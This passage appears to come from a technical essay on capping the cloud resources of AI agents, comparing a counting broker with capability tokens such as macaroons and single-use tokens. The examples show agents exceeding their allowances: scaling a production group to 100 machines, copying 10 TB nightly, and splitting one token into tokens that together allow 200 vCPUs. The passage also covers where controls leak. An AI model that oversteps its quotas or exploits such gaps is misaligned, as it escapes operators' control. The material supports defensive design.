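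If an agent needs only EC2, a separate account with a quota of 32 vCPUs sets the same limit as the broker and leaves no code to maintain. The broker is worth maintaining when the agent has to act in a shared account or use a service without a suitable quota. If an agent tries to raise the minimum size of a production autoscaling group from 10 machines to 100, the broker can count the 90 extra machines and refuse the request. With a storage allowance of 30 TB, the broker could also have refused the fourth copy requested by the agent that copied a 10 TB data set every night.

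### Limits carried in the token

A limit can also be part of the credential. In *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, which predates their broker design, He and Yu (2026) turn an approved proposal into a temporary identity that limits the action, the resource and the time, and includes any obligations the holder must meet. In their example, an agent may terminate a specific virtual machine within a time window, perhaps after checking its traffic again.

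Requests to terminate a machine don't need to be counted, because terminating it twice has no further effect, whereas each repeated creation request adds a machine. A token can limit each request to 4 vCPUs, but enforcing a total of 32 vCPUs requires a running count, which neither tokens nor permission checks keep. If two servers kept separate records, each would allow 32 vCPUs, for a total of 64. If they shared one record, they would be doing the counting broker's job.

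Copies of a token cause the same problem. Zhu and Wang mention macaroons, a token format in which any holder can add restrictions but nobody can remove them. An agent could use them to give each subagent a narrower token without contacting the issuer. But if it has a token for 32 vCPUs and makes ten tokens for 20 vCPUs each, the new tokens together allow 200 vCPUs, even though each is narrower than the original. The shared budget that Parkinson and colleagues propose avoids this because the issuer stores it in one place.

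Single-use tokens come closer to limiting the total. An issuer could give the agent eight, each good for one machine with 4 vCPUs, so the agent could start at most 32 vCPUs in total. The servers would still need a record of used tokens, like the table of one-time numbers in He and Yu's broker. Deleting a machine wouldn't return its token, so an agent that starts and deletes one machine an hour would run out after eight hours.

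Tokens have advantages over a broker. Checking one adds almost no delay, and agents can keep working while the issuer is offline. However, EC2 accepts only AWS's own credentials and policy conditions, so a custom token needs a proxy that understands it, and every request then passes through an extra service, as it would with a broker. Revoking a token is also slower. He and Yu's broker rejected revoked approvals within 5.2 seconds, while a token that servers check without contacting another service works until it expires. An operator can therefore use narrow tokens for reading data and restarting known machines, and send requests that create something through the broker.
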